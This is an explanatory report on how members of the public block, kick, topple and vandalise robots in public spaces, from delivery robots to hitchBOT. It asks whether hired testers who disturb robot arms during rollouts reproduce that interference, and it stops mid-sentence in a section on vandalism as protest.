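# Robot abuse by the public and whether hired testers reproduce it

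## Robots in public and the testers who stand in for the public

Robots now work in shopping malls, museums and train stations and on city sidewalks, where some people block them, kick them, tip them over, steal from them and occasionally destroy them. Robot abuse is hostile behavior such as insulting, kicking or breaking a robot. Interference is broader and covers any deliberate human act that hinders a robot's task, whether by a curious child, a protester or a vandal.

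Companies want to know before release how their robots will cope with the public, and one way to find out is to pay testers to disturb the robots. It is an open question whether these testers behave enough like the public for the results to be useful. Answering it requires some knowledge of the robots whose treatment has been documented and of the testers' daily work.

### The robots on record

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) lists malls, museums, transport hubs, universities, city centers and sidewalks among the public places where researchers have deployed robots. The mall robots most relevant to this report are research machines in Japan with a humanlike upper body, arms for gesturing and a wheeled base. Children obstructed these robots and sometimes hit them.

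Sidewalk delivery robots are lidded boxes on wheels that carry takeout food. Serve Robotics, an Uber spinoff, went from about 100 robots to roughly 2,000 in a year, according to TechSpot, while its rivals Starship and Coco run fleets in the low thousands. Serve operates in Los Angeles, Atlanta, Dallas-Fort Worth, Miami, Chicago and Fort Lauderdale, according to The Robot Report. Starship pioneered robot delivery on college campuses, starting at George Mason University in 2019 and later expanding to 67 campuses. These robots navigate well enough on their own, but the one in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) could not get up after a fall. Anyone who tips over such a robot stops its delivery until someone else rights it.

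Security robots are wheeled machines that patrol parking lots and shopping centers with cameras. Robotaxis are driverless cars that people pay to ride in. They are heavier and faster than the other robots, and they sometimes have a passenger inside.

Two Canadian researchers built hitchBOT as an experiment in whether robots can trust people. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *hitchBOT* describes a robot with a plastic bucket for a body, pool noodles for limbs and an arm that rose into a hitchhiking position. Because it could not travel by itself, it depended on strangers to lift it into their cars. Many did, until someone in Philadelphia tore it apart in August 2015.

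Most of the record concerns wheeled robots without working arms. People have had thousands of chances to stand in front of a delivery robot, but very few to snatch a cup from a robot reaching for it. Developers' tests of robot arms involve the second kind of encounter, so any comparison between testers and the public has to account for differences between the robots as well as between the people.

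### What a hired tester does

A hired tester is someone a developer or evaluator pays to disturb a robot to expose its failures. Testers often test a manipulation policy, the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into arm and hand movements. A rollout is one attempt by the robot at a task, from start to finish. A perturbation is a physical disturbance during the task, such as a push, a blocked path, a covered camera, or a moved object.

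Suppose a tester puts a cup on a table and instructs the robot to place it on a shelf. When the gripper is about a hand's width from the cup, the tester slides the cup to the left. A policy that computes one movement at a time from the newest camera image can redirect the arm toward the cup, but one that computes a batch of movements in advance may close the gripper on air and then have to use later images to bring the arm back.

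As the arm comes around for a second attempt, the tester grabs the forearm and holds it back. This time the cup is where the cameras show it, but the arm does not go where the policy sends it. Depending on the controller, the arm gives way, pushes harder or shuts down. After a few seconds the tester lets go, watches for a lurch, and notes whether the cup reaches the shelf.

Much of a tester's work is routine. In *RoboArena* (2025), a distributed scheme for comparing general-purpose robot policies, evaluators rearrange the objects in front of the robot, write an instruction, and run two policies back to back without knowing which is which. Each rollout ends when the robot finishes or the time runs out, and the evaluator grades its progress from 0 to 100. A perturbation test can follow the same procedure, except that the evaluator also interferes by hand during the rollout.

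Published results from such tests vary widely. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robot arms on household and factory-like tasks and then had people disturb them as they worked. People pulled at a towel while the robot folded it, dragged and tapped objects, and twisted against the robot's hand for up to four seconds as it unscrewed something. The robots still succeeded about 96% of the time. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RobotAgentBench*, reported much lower scores for a two-armed household robot. One disturbance was moving a coffee machine while the robot poured beans into it. On the physical robot, the best of three systems earned a task-progress score of 30.0, compared with 42.7 for the same system in simulation.

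Those two results are not directly comparable. Lei and colleagues measured completed tasks after intensive training on those same tasks. Mao and colleagues measured partial progress on a broader set of chores, and their robustness score combines human interventions with changes in the lighting. Together, the results show that "robust to people" means little without knowing who the people were and what they did.

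A simulated push is a cheaper substitute for one from a tester. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), simulated pushes to the arm in mid-task lowered the success rates of ten policies by an average of 4.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.2 to 6.5. The software moves the arm to a displaced pose, sets its velocity to zero and carries along any block in the gripper. This reproduces the result of a shove, but not a person who keeps holding the arm afterward.

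### From the test to the street

When a robot finishes its task despite a tester's disturbances, the developer concludes that it will also finish, or at least fail safely, when strangers disturb it. This conclusion is sound only if the tester's disturbances resemble those of strangers and there are enough of them. Physical testing is slow. Researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real-world trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025).

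If a robot completes thirty rollouts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound covers only the disturbances the tester applied. An act that happens to one robot in a thousand on any given day will happen about twice a day in a fleet of 2,000. A tester with thirty rollouts has to think of such an act, because they will almost never produce it by chance.

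Testing a robot in public does not necessarily show how it would handle abuse. Lei and colleagues also put their juice-making robot in a shopping mall, where it served customers for about seven hours without failure. That is good evidence of how it works with customers who want juice, but weak evidence of how it would work with people who want to see what happens when they grab the arm. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) calls college campuses, where delivery robots bring students their food, a "chaotic, real-world proving ground" for robotics companies. It also reports that the students have come to love the robots, and a robot's record among people who love it may not carry over to a downtown sidewalk at midnight.

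Both settings lack the deployment adversary, a person who deliberately interferes with a robot after it has been deployed among the public. "Adversary" describes the person's effect on the task and doesn't imply malice. The term covers a man who kicks a delivery robot as well as the 78-year-old in Philadelphia who habitually stands in front of such robots, described in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026).

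### Foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers have an older phrase that covers some of the same behavior. In ISO 12100, its general standard for machinery safety, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This wording is still current. ISO is revising the standard and opened a ballot on a new draft on July 20, 2026, but the preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) keeps the definition word for word. The European Union uses nearly the same words in its Machinery Regulation, which starts to apply on January 20, 2027, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). The EU version defines misuse relative to the instructions for use rather than the designer's intention.

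The phrase only partly fits robot abuse. ISO 12100 counts only injury and damage to health as harm, not damage to property, so it doesn't cover a kick that cracks a robot's casing unless somebody could get hurt, for example because the robot then rolls into a pedestrian. The definition also requires *use*, and a person who topples a passing robot is hardly using it. The maker of a delivery robot can't rely on the standard for industrial robots either, since ISO (2025) excludes service robots to which the public has access.

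A separate clause of the EU regulation comes closer to the idea of a deployment adversary. It requires manufacturers to design control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. A third party need not be a user, which removes one difficulty. But the clause is still too narrow, because it leaves out people who mean no harm, such as a curious seven-year-old, and interference that usually creates no hazard, such as a protester blocking a robot's path.

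ISO tells designers to judge what is readily predictable mostly from what has already happened. The risk assessment should draw on the accident, incident and malfunction history of the machine or similar ones, and cover people with very little awareness of the hazards, among them members of the public, "including children". ISO also warns that a short accident history is no reason to presume a low risk.

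By that test, the kicking of delivery robots is plainly foreseeable. Liang and colleagues cite earlier design advice to expect vandalism and bullying. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, treats repairs to robots that people have kicked, ridden on or defaced as a natural part of sharing public space, according to Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026). ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a designer also needs to find out, separately, how often people will kick a robot, how hard they will kick it and what else they will do to it.

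In a representative test, disturbances occur in about the same proportions as in deployment, so the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate on the street. In a worst-case test, the tester looks for the most damaging disturbance, so the result shows how severe a failure can be but not how often it happens. Suppose nine in ten acts of interference with a delivery robot are blocked paths, after which it fails to deliver 5% of the time, and one in ten is a tipping, after which it always fails. The representative failure rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, and the worst-case rate is 100%. A tester who splits the day evenly between blocking and tipping will measure 52.5%. A tester who never thinks of tipping will measure 5%, which underestimates both the representative and the worst-case rates.

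### Motive, persistence and invention

Whether hired testers reproduce the public's abuse of robots depends on how closely they match the public in why they interfere, how long they persist, and what they think of doing. A tester could match the public on one of these and differ greatly on another.

Testers are paid to find failures and have the robot owner's permission. The public has no such arrangement. Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas* quotes a statement that newly arrived delivery robots attract curiosity and that some people may try to "test" them. The Business Times reports that three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a delivery robot onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". These motives matter to an engineer because they can affect what a person does next, even though a shove of a given force moves the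 robot equally far whatever the motive. Someone who is curious may wander off once the robot stops, while someone who wanted it to stop may see that as a success and do it again.

Persistence means how long, how often and against what resistance a person keeps interfering. The tests seem to reproduce little of it. The longest disturbance that Lei and colleagues describe lasts four seconds, and the push in *CALVIN-MAX* has no duration. A rollout's time limit also ends the tester's interference, whereas the retired professor in Philadelphia has no time limit and reportedly intends to continue after her arrest.

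The last part concerns repertoire, the set of distinct kinds of interference that a group of people produces. Mao and colleagues built six task variants for their robustness test, including lighting changes. The public does not work from a list. A man in Miami, for example, tried to throw a delivery robot off a bridge. Testers do have an advantage if they know where the cameras are and how far ahead the policy plans, because they can then take a cup at the worst possible moment. Passersby lack this knowledge, but there are so many of them that one of them could do something nobody at the company had considered.

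## What counts as interference and how often it is recorded

Comparing testers with the public requires figures for how often people do things like block a delivery robot or kick one over, and those figures depend on what the observer counts as an incident. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a field study of how people respond to gifts from a small humanoid robot, twenty-one people took cookies without permission. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them pressed its power button repeatedly. The researchers counted all of this as abuse, but an observer who counted only blows might have recorded none.

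### Two definitions of robot abuse

In 2015 research on children in a Japanese shopping mall, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues defined robot abuse as verbal or behavioral offences that are "frequently repeated" and infringe on the robot's role or its humanlike characteristics. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* reproduces their wording.

Because the definition mentions the robot's role, it covers some abuse that involves no contact. Moving around the mall was part of the robot's job, so a child who kept standing in its way was abusing it. The mention of humanlike characteristics brings in insults, and probably also folding the robot's arms or bending its joints. The definition also requires repetition, much like the usual idea of bullying, in which one shove is not enough.

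Other researchers have loosened that condition. In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda count it as abuse when people push, pull or otherwise attack a robot, insult it, or keep getting in its way. Only the blocking has to persist, so a single push is enough. In *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets*, Naggita, Athiley and colleagues (2022) attribute to the mall research a definition that says "persistent" instead of "frequently repeated" and covers violations of a robot's animal-like nature as well as its humanlike one.

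Even the mall researchers did not always apply their full definition of abuse. Kanda, Nomura and colleagues (2016), in *Why do children abuse robots?*, interviewed children whose abuse was serious and included physical contact. Children who only blocked the robot also met the definition but were probably not interviewed.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the rival definition, based on earlier work, in which robot abuse means actions by users that "resemble human-on-human aggression". The actions don't have to be repeated, so one kick qualifies. However, the definition leaves out the robot's role, so it excludes most ways of stopping a robot without attacking it.

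Resemblance is also hard to judge when the robot doesn't look like a person. Yang and colleagues showed 201 people one of three videos, in which someone broke the legs off a six-legged robot one by one, kicked over a two-legged robot, or struck and shoved a humanoid. Viewers' anger averaged 3.04 for the six-legged robot, against 4.19 and 4.12 for the other two. Some viewers thought the leg-breaking was a technical test, and one supposed its purpose was to see whether the robot would adapt to shorter legs. Because the acts differed as well as the robots, the experiment can't isolate the effect of shape. But it suggests that observers asked to spot "aggression" would be slower to recognize it when the robot is a lidded box on wheels.

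A definition can also rest on intent. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017) defines aggression as behavior "meant to damage, insult, or belittle another". This worked well in the experiment because the aggressor was a confederate, someone who posed as a participant while working for the researchers, so they knew the intent behind the behavior. The definition is harder to apply on a sidewalk, where observers don't know what a stranger intends.

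### Hard cases

A pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot once, to see it stop, has not abused it under any of these definitions. The pedestrian does not repeat the act, attack the robot or intend to harm it.

Avride, which makes the Uber Eats delivery robots in Philadelphia, takes a similar view. In a statement printed in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026), the company said some people will "test" a new robot by stepping in front of it or trying to interact with it, and called this "a known and expected phase". Its robots usually stop, wait and carry on once the person has finished. Avride said most people satisfy their curiosity "within a minute or so".

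If twenty curious people on one route each delay the robot by a minute, dinner can arrive twenty minutes late without anyone having abused the robot. Nomura's definition doesn't specify whether the repeated acts must come from the same person, but the delay is the same either way.

Avride issued its statement after a rougher incident in Philadelphia. Around midnight on a Saturday in late March 2026, two people came upon an Uber Eats robot at Juniper and Locust Streets. According to Chebanenko, the robot was kicked twice, the second kick knocked it over, and the pair eventually set it back on its wheels. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley filmed the incident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026). The robots had been in the city for 18 days. Earlier that month, a pedestrian had sat on one during a delivery, and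 someone else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it.

The Philadelphia pair committed abuse as Yang and colleagues define it, because kicking someone to the ground is plainly aggression between humans. Under Nomura's definition they probably did not, since two kicks on one night are hardly "frequently repeated". Their intent is unknown. They may have set the robot upright out of remorse, as part of the joke, or to see whether it still worked. Avride also seems to have been unsure how to view such behaviour. In the longer version of its statement, which Fox News published, the company described the testing of new robots as normal curiosity, then referred to "these few cases of vandalism in Philadelphia" and said that it does not condone intentional damage.

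The results are reversed for a protester who only stands still, as the retired professor in Philadelphia does. Yang's definition excludes this because standing still doesn't resemble an ordinary form of assault. Nomura's includes it, provided that standing in the way counts as a behavioral offence, because the protester repeatedly returns to stop the robot from doing its job. A developer who tested only for abuse would therefore prepare for the kick under Yang's definition and for the blockade under Nomura's. Read literally, Nomura's repetition condition also excludes the best-known attack on a robot, the destruction of hitchBOT, because it happened only once.

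The case of Li Gordon-Washington is hard to classify. In April 2026 an Avride robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into her from behind at a Philadelphia intersection and, she said, came at her once or twice more. She kicked it. *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, calls the kick a knee-jerk reaction. Avride described the collision as "minor contact" while the robot was completing a turn. The kick looks like aggression but may have been closer to self-defense. If it was purely a reflex, it was not deliberate and falls outside even the broad notion of interference. A developer would still want to know what the robot does when it runs into someone and that person kicks it.

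*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) recounts a 2007 video in which staff of the technology site DVICE tested a Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, by hitting it, smashing it against a table and strangling it. The paper accepts that there were good reasons for the tests but treats the staff's laughter as a lack of empathy. If abuse is defined by its resemblance to human aggression, the DVICE staff abused the Pleo, and testers who shove robots as part of their job are also abusing them.

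### What a tester needs to write down

Interference is the better category for testing because it covers any deliberate hindrance, whether by a curious pedestrian, someone who kicks the robot or a protester. It also includes pressing the power button, which has no counterpart in violence between people and can end a delivery at once.

A useful record of the Philadelphia incident would give the number of kicks, where they landed, how hard they were, how long the robot lay on the sidewalk and whether it resumed its delivery once upright, all of which a tester could reproduce. The description "Two hostile people attacked the robot" gives a tester almost nothing to reproduce and may not be true.

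Motives are worth studying because they help to predict what someone will do next, but the definition of an incident doesn't need to include them for that reason, since the record can include what the person did next. In Philadelphia, the people who knocked the robot down also picked it up, which mattered more to the delivery than how they felt.

To call interference "deliberate", an observer still has to judge intent, but only whether the person meant to get in the way, which is often visible, and not whether they meant harm. Some cases will remain unclear, as when someone stops a robot while trying to photograph it. The sensible course is to log every hindrance and mark it as deliberate, accidental or uncertain. Gordon-Washington's kick would then be logged as uncertain, and an engineer could still find it.

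### The available counts

None of the published counts works this way. The most specific comes from Kiwibot, whose small delivery robots began serving students around the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017. Its chief executive, Felipe Chávez, said vandalism had been reported during about 1,600 of 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley, or 2%.

The 1,600 figure seems to come from Chávez's remarks to The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?*. The article probably dates from the winter of 2019–20, because it describes students mourning the robots as the winter break began. In November 2019, The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* had put the total at more than 60,000 deliveries. The Bold Italic does not say what Kiwibot counted as vandalism or who reported it. In 2026, Wilkins's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble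 as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* made the claim slightly stronger by omitting the word "reported" and stating that 1,600 deliveries "involved incidents of vandalism".

Both the 1,600 and the 80,000 are doubtful. The New York Times describes students who put a Kiwibot behind a traffic barrier, so a courier had to retrieve the burrito. This was interference, but nobody broke anything, and it is unclear whether the 1,600 includes it. The same courier said that nearly half his orders traveled the whole way on foot or by Segway. If that was typical, and if the 80,000 included such orders, the rate per robot delivery would be nearer 4%. However, workers in Colombia supervised the Kiwibots remotely, so they may have been more likely to notice a kick than the operators of a fleet that mostly drives itself.

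Chicago's records are sparser but more concrete. In 2025, Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. A few appeared to involve hostile people. In July someone "recovered" a Coco robot from a canal, and in December three Serve robots were "flipped".

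That makes four robots, or one for every 7,500 miles. Including the canal case is an inference, because "recovered" does not explain how the robot got into the water, and delivery robots can have accidents without human interference. *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that one in Florida drove onto railroad tracks as a train approached. Two of the flipped robots, Cassius and Sandra, were stationary at the time, and the third, Valerie, was on a delivery. A count like Kiwibot's, which covers only deliveries, would have left out Cassius and Sandra.

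Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Semafor in April 2026 that problems such as kicking and defacement arose in less than 1% of 100,000 trips. That month, he said in Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026) that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries (0.11%) were incomplete. By June, according to Kashani (2026) in *Building Robots in Public*, robots were delivering 99.8% of the orders they had picked up, leaving 0.2% undelivered.

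The 11 incomplete deliveries include falls and infrastructure problems as well as human interference, so people stopped at most 11 of the 10,000 deliveries. If interference affected close to 1% of trips, it would have occurred on about 100 of them, and the food would still have arrived on roughly nine in ten of those. This is consistent with Kashani's statement to Semafor that the robots are "built to handle being kicked over". A company's delivery rate is therefore a poor measure of how often people interfere with its robots.

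Serve's competitors disclose even less. Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Business Insider that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and that interference was so rare that Starship did not track it as a major metric. The theft record is impressive, but the claim about interference is weaker, because a company that doesn't track interference closely has little basis for saying how rare it is. At Kiwibot's rate, nine million deliveries would include 180,000 with reported vandalism. Starship's number is presumably far lower, but Heinla gave no figure.

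Zach Rash of the delivery robot company Coco called abuse and vandalism "immaterial to the business". He had feared that people would treat the robots like rental scooters, which people in Los Angeles kicked over and threw into trees, and which he said would "evaporate in a week". People could interfere with the robots a great deal without materially affecting the business.

Avride says Philadelphia has not seen "an exceptional level" of vandalism compared with other cities. It also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has no publicly available data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

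All four companies have an interest in making the problem sound small, since they need permits, restaurants and investors. Serious attacks are still probably rare per delivery, because companies could hardly expand to thousands of robots if people were destroying them every week. But a tester needs a much more precise finding than "rare enough to run a business."

### What the records leave out

Police files contain few reports of attacks on robots. Serve told Semafor that it doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous. Philadelphia's police were not investigating either of the March incidents, though they said that vandals could face a charge of criminal mischief. Starship did go to the police over graffiti on its robots in Sheffield, England. A comparison of police reports would therefore partly measure how readily each company reports incidents.

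Government records are also incomplete. Pennsylvania requires operators to report incidents to its transportation department within 24 hours. The department told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Gordon-Washington's collision in April was the first officially reported in the state. The kicks at Juniper and Locust had been caught on video weeks earlier, but evidently no one had officially reported them. No federal agency tracks these incidents. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested contacting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which replied that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle under its statute. Gordon-Washington needed about ten phone calls to make her complaint.

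Most existing channels collect complaints about robots and record little about people hitting them. Chicago, which has about 100 delivery robots, added a category for them to its 311 complaint system in December 2025, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). A resident's petition against the robots has gathered more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field. Operators send the city monthly reports, but critics quoted in WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) are still asking the city to release safety data. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot* page lists a collision with a Waymo robotaxi and a crash into a bus shelter.

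Online video has the opposite bias, because nobody uploads the thousands of trips on which pedestrians walked past. The Sacramento clip drew nearly 2.5 million views, according to The Business Times, but it shows one incident. Kashani's complaint that each clip "travels faster than the context behind it" is self-serving but correct. Testers should collect videos because they are good evidence that an act is possible, but videos can't show how common the act is.

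Some incidents also go unrecorded because bystanders help the robot. The Business Times describes a Los Angeles man, Jag Gonzalez, who found a robot face down on the sidewalk and set it upright, as he had done with others before. Three hours later, he saw a pedestrian kicking the same robot on another corner. If the food still arrived, a log of completed deliveries would show neither incident.

Minor obstruction is the easiest kind of interference to miss. A reporter for The Philadelphia Inquirer watched one robot for an hour in May 2026 and saw a group of schoolchildren surround it, shouting "clanker", a slang insult for robots, until a passerby shooed them away. The robot stopped, waited and went on, as Avride designed it to. Nobody damaged it, so there was no repair bill and nothing to report to the police.

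The best evidence on such small acts comes from people who followed robots and took notes. For *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022), graduate students observed Kiwibots for twelve hours in downtown San José and a nearby mall in fall 2021, keeping their distance to avoid influencing anyone. The most common reaction was taking pictures, followed by "messing with" the robot, which ranged from blocking it by accident to stepping in front of it out of curiosity and, in rare cases, doing so continually. The students saw no vandalism, and bystanders helped whenever a robot tipped over or got stuck.

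This is consistent with Kiwibot's 2% figure from Berkeley. If a robot made two deliveries an hour, it would make 24 in twelve hours, and at a 2% rate there would be about a 62% chance of seeing no vandalism. Twelve hours of daytime observation can show that obstruction is common, but that is far too little to measure how often people kick robots at night. The students also counted accidental and deliberate blocking together, so a tester can't use their tally to work out the ratio of blocked paths to toppled robots that a representative test would need.

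## Why people interfere with robots

Even a complete count of blocked paths and kicks would not explain why people do these things. Asking the people responsible seldom works on a sidewalk, because most people who kick a robot walk off before anyone can question them. The best attempt took place in the Japanese mall, where Nomura, Kanda and colleagues interviewed children who had seriously abused the robot.

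### The children's reasons

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a remote-controlled Robovie 2 robot that patrolled a shopping complex in Osaka. The robot politely asked anyone in its path to step aside, and turned and went the other way if they didn't move. Some children blocked it on purpose, called it names, and punched or kicked it. Over 13 days, researchers obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged 5 to 9.

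Most of these children had abused the robot because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% called it humanlike and 13% machinelike, which would be 17 and 3 of the 23 children.

About half of the 23 interviewed children believed that the robot could perceive the abuse. IEEE Spectrum made a stronger claim, that half thought the abuse was "stressful or painful" for the robot. A child might believe the first but not the second, thinking that the robot noticed a kick but did not mind it. "Half" is also a rough figure because so few children were interviewed. If 12 of the 23 held the belief, the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 71%, assuming the interviewed children were typical of those who abused the robot.

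Most of the Osaka children said the robot they hit and kicked was humanlike, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abuse robots because they see them as objects. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, has suggested a similar explanation for attacks on Waymo's robotaxis. In Tech Policy Lab's *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (2025), he calls the cars more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox and doubts that people would treat something more like a person that way. Adults may not be very different from the children. Lindsay Ouellette, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on robot abuse at Temple University, found people about as willing to harm a delivery robot with human features as one without, according to the local news site Billy Penn (2026).

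The children's explanations may be unreliable. An adult was asking a small child to explain hitting something, and wanting to see what the robot would do is a convenient excuse as well as a plausible reason. A five-year-old who joined in because an older child had started may not realize that was why. The researchers also observed that children mostly abused the robot in groups with no adult nearby, so a child who talks only about the robot leaves out the part the group may have played.

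Researchers can test the curiosity explanation without asking people why they interfere. If people interfere to see a reaction, a robot that reacts should attract more interference than one that does nothing, at least until people have seen everything it does. A child could get two reactions from Robovie, a polite request and a retreat.

### When the robot objects

In *Too good to be true*, a small humanoid robot called Nao told people not to touch it when they did so uninvited, and not to take cookies without permission when they stole them. Two people quickly walked away after hearing this. Most of the others were amused and touched the robot more, until the experimenters had to go over and stop them.

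Nobody abused the human who offered cookies in the robot's place. People may have had less respect for the robot, or they may have held back with the human because a person could witness what they did. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

A robot in a British church got a worse response from one group of visitors when it ended their conversation. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes three days with a Furhat, a tabletop robot head with a projected face, which surveyed visitors on their way out and answered questions about the church's history. After consulting the church, the researchers had programmed it to end a conversation if someone repeatedly strayed from the subject. The group tried increasingly off-topic remarks, and when the robot stopped talking to them, one member called it "a whore".

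The order of events suggests that the group began by playing with the robot, and that the insult was a response to being cut off. The insult could equally have been a joke for the rest of the group. The robot's voice was designed to sound female, which probably affected the choice of word. The evidence is a single incident in the field notes of an observer roaming the church, with no video to check. Still, the abuse came after the robot's defense had worked, which gives developers a reason to test what people do at that point.

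Other visitors interfered with the robot without being hostile to it. Some mistook its external microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which ruined the sound. A couple leaned on the microphone's stand while photographing the church. People who wanted a video of their conversation held their phones in front of their faces, hiding the eyes and mouths that the robot's camera needed to capture. Blair and colleagues attribute such trouble partly to a conflict of goals, since the visitors had come to see the church rather than the robot. Much of this was accidental, but a visitor who steps into a cordoned-off area for a better picture is deliberately putting the picture first.

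### hitchBOT's unknown attackers

Nobody has been able to ask hitchBOT's attackers anything, because nobody knows who they were. This has not stopped people from explaining the attack.

Frauke Zeller and David Harris Smith, who created hitchBOT in 2013, gave it what they called a "yard-sale aesthetic" to make it look playful and harmless. It had a cake saver to protect its head, an LED display for a face, rubber gloves and Wellington boots. It was about the size of a kindergartener and came with a child's booster seat so that a driver could strap it in. It could hold a basic conversation, and its creators could track it by GPS.

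The first hitchBOT traveled unaccompanied across Canada, from Halifax to Victoria, in nearly four weeks, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. A couple reportedly took it camping, some young men took it sightseeing, and it received an Anishinaabemowin name meaning "Iron Woman" at a First Nations powwow. By the end of the trip, it had more than 95,000 followers on social media. Its creators then built a second hitchBOT, which toured Germany in February 2015 and the Netherlands in June.

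HitchBOT's European trips were weaker tests than the Canadian one, although people often contrast this record of kindness with what happened in the United States. A television crew followed the robot through Germany, and its makers, Zeller and Smith, traveled with it in the Netherlands, so anyone who wanted to damage it would have had to do so in front of witnesses.

In July 2015 the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT set off from Massachusetts for San Francisco. It went to a baseball game in Boston and to Times Square. It had traveled only about 300 miles when it reached Philadelphia, according to MIT Technology Review's *Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common* (2015). Smith and Zeller's *The Death and Lives of hitchBOT* (2017) says it was waiting on a park bench for its next ride in the early hours of August 1. Unknown attackers tore off its arms, broke its legs, stripped out its electronics and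 left its headless body in a park.

The robot took a photograph every 20 minutes, and none showed an attacker. Its body was a bucket with pool-noodle limbs, so someone could easily have destroyed it between two photographs.

The last people seen with hitchBOT were Jesse Wellens and Ed Bassmaster, two YouTubers known for pranks. After news of the robot's destruction broke, they released what looked like security-camera footage of it. They later admitted the footage was a hoax and denied harming the robot. They said they made the video to fool the news media after reporters began contacting them about the attack. Zeller and Smith had no interest in finding the culprit or pressing charges, and the case has never been solved.

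The damage fits several motives. Removing the electronics suggests theft, and the missing head could be a trophy. Neither required breaking the legs, which looks more like rage or drunken fun. More than one person may have been involved, for different reasons, or someone may have found the wrecked robot and taken the head afterward.

Commentators have linked the attack on hitchBOT to larger themes. MIT Technology Review compared it to the sabotage of robots in workplaces. *Rage against robots* (Oravec, 2023) cites it as a possible example of anti-robot fervor. Many people blamed Philadelphia, although Zeller said it could have happened anywhere. The workplace comparison seems the weakest of these, since hitchBOT did no work and threatened nobody's job. The Philadelphia Inquirer got even a basic fact wrong in 2026, when it recalled the robot's journey to "walk cross-country", because hitchBOT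 could not walk. A tester can learn something from the circumstances of the attack (an unattended robot, a public bench and the small hours of the morning), but hardly anything about motive.

### Vandalism as protest

*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from a leading conference on human–robot interaction, draws on sociological theories of vandalism to argue that some attacks on robots are ideological or political, contrary to the common view that they are senseless or immoral. Its three cases are hitchBOT, a Knightscope K5 security robot in San Francisco in 2017, and the Waymo robotaxis that people burned in Los Angeles in 2025. The paper argues that people use some of these acts to express something or to gain something in a wider struggle, so explanations based only on individual psychology or the robot's design miss their purpose.

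Sociologists have long classified ordinary vandalism by the offender's purpose. *Defacing the map* (2014), a study of vandalism in online maps, summarizes an influential classification that the criminologist Stanley Cohen published in 1973. Cohen listed five purposes: theft, drawing attention to a political or social cause, revenge, play, and venting rage. In 1987, Sutton added the wish for status among peers. The scheme is useful for studying robot abuse because it separates acts that look identical, but applying it requires knowing the person's purpose, which is hard to tell from watching the act.

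Nobody knows why hitchBOT's attackers did it. The remains are consistent with theft, play or rage. Evidence of a political purpose would be a message, a demand or a target that stood for something the attackers opposed, and they left no known message. They may have attacked it just because it was a robot, but that explanation would fit any attack on a robot.

The San Francisco case is stronger. An animal shelter used the robot to patrol sidewalks where homeless people had camped, and critics saw it as a way to drive them away. A group of "angry protestors" covered it with a tarp, pushed it over and smeared it with barbecue sauce, according to a Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *Should We Be Allowed To Kick Robots?*. A tarp makes sense for someone who objects to the robot's cameras, because it blocks their view. The sauce might have been meant to block the sensors too, or it might have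 been a joke.

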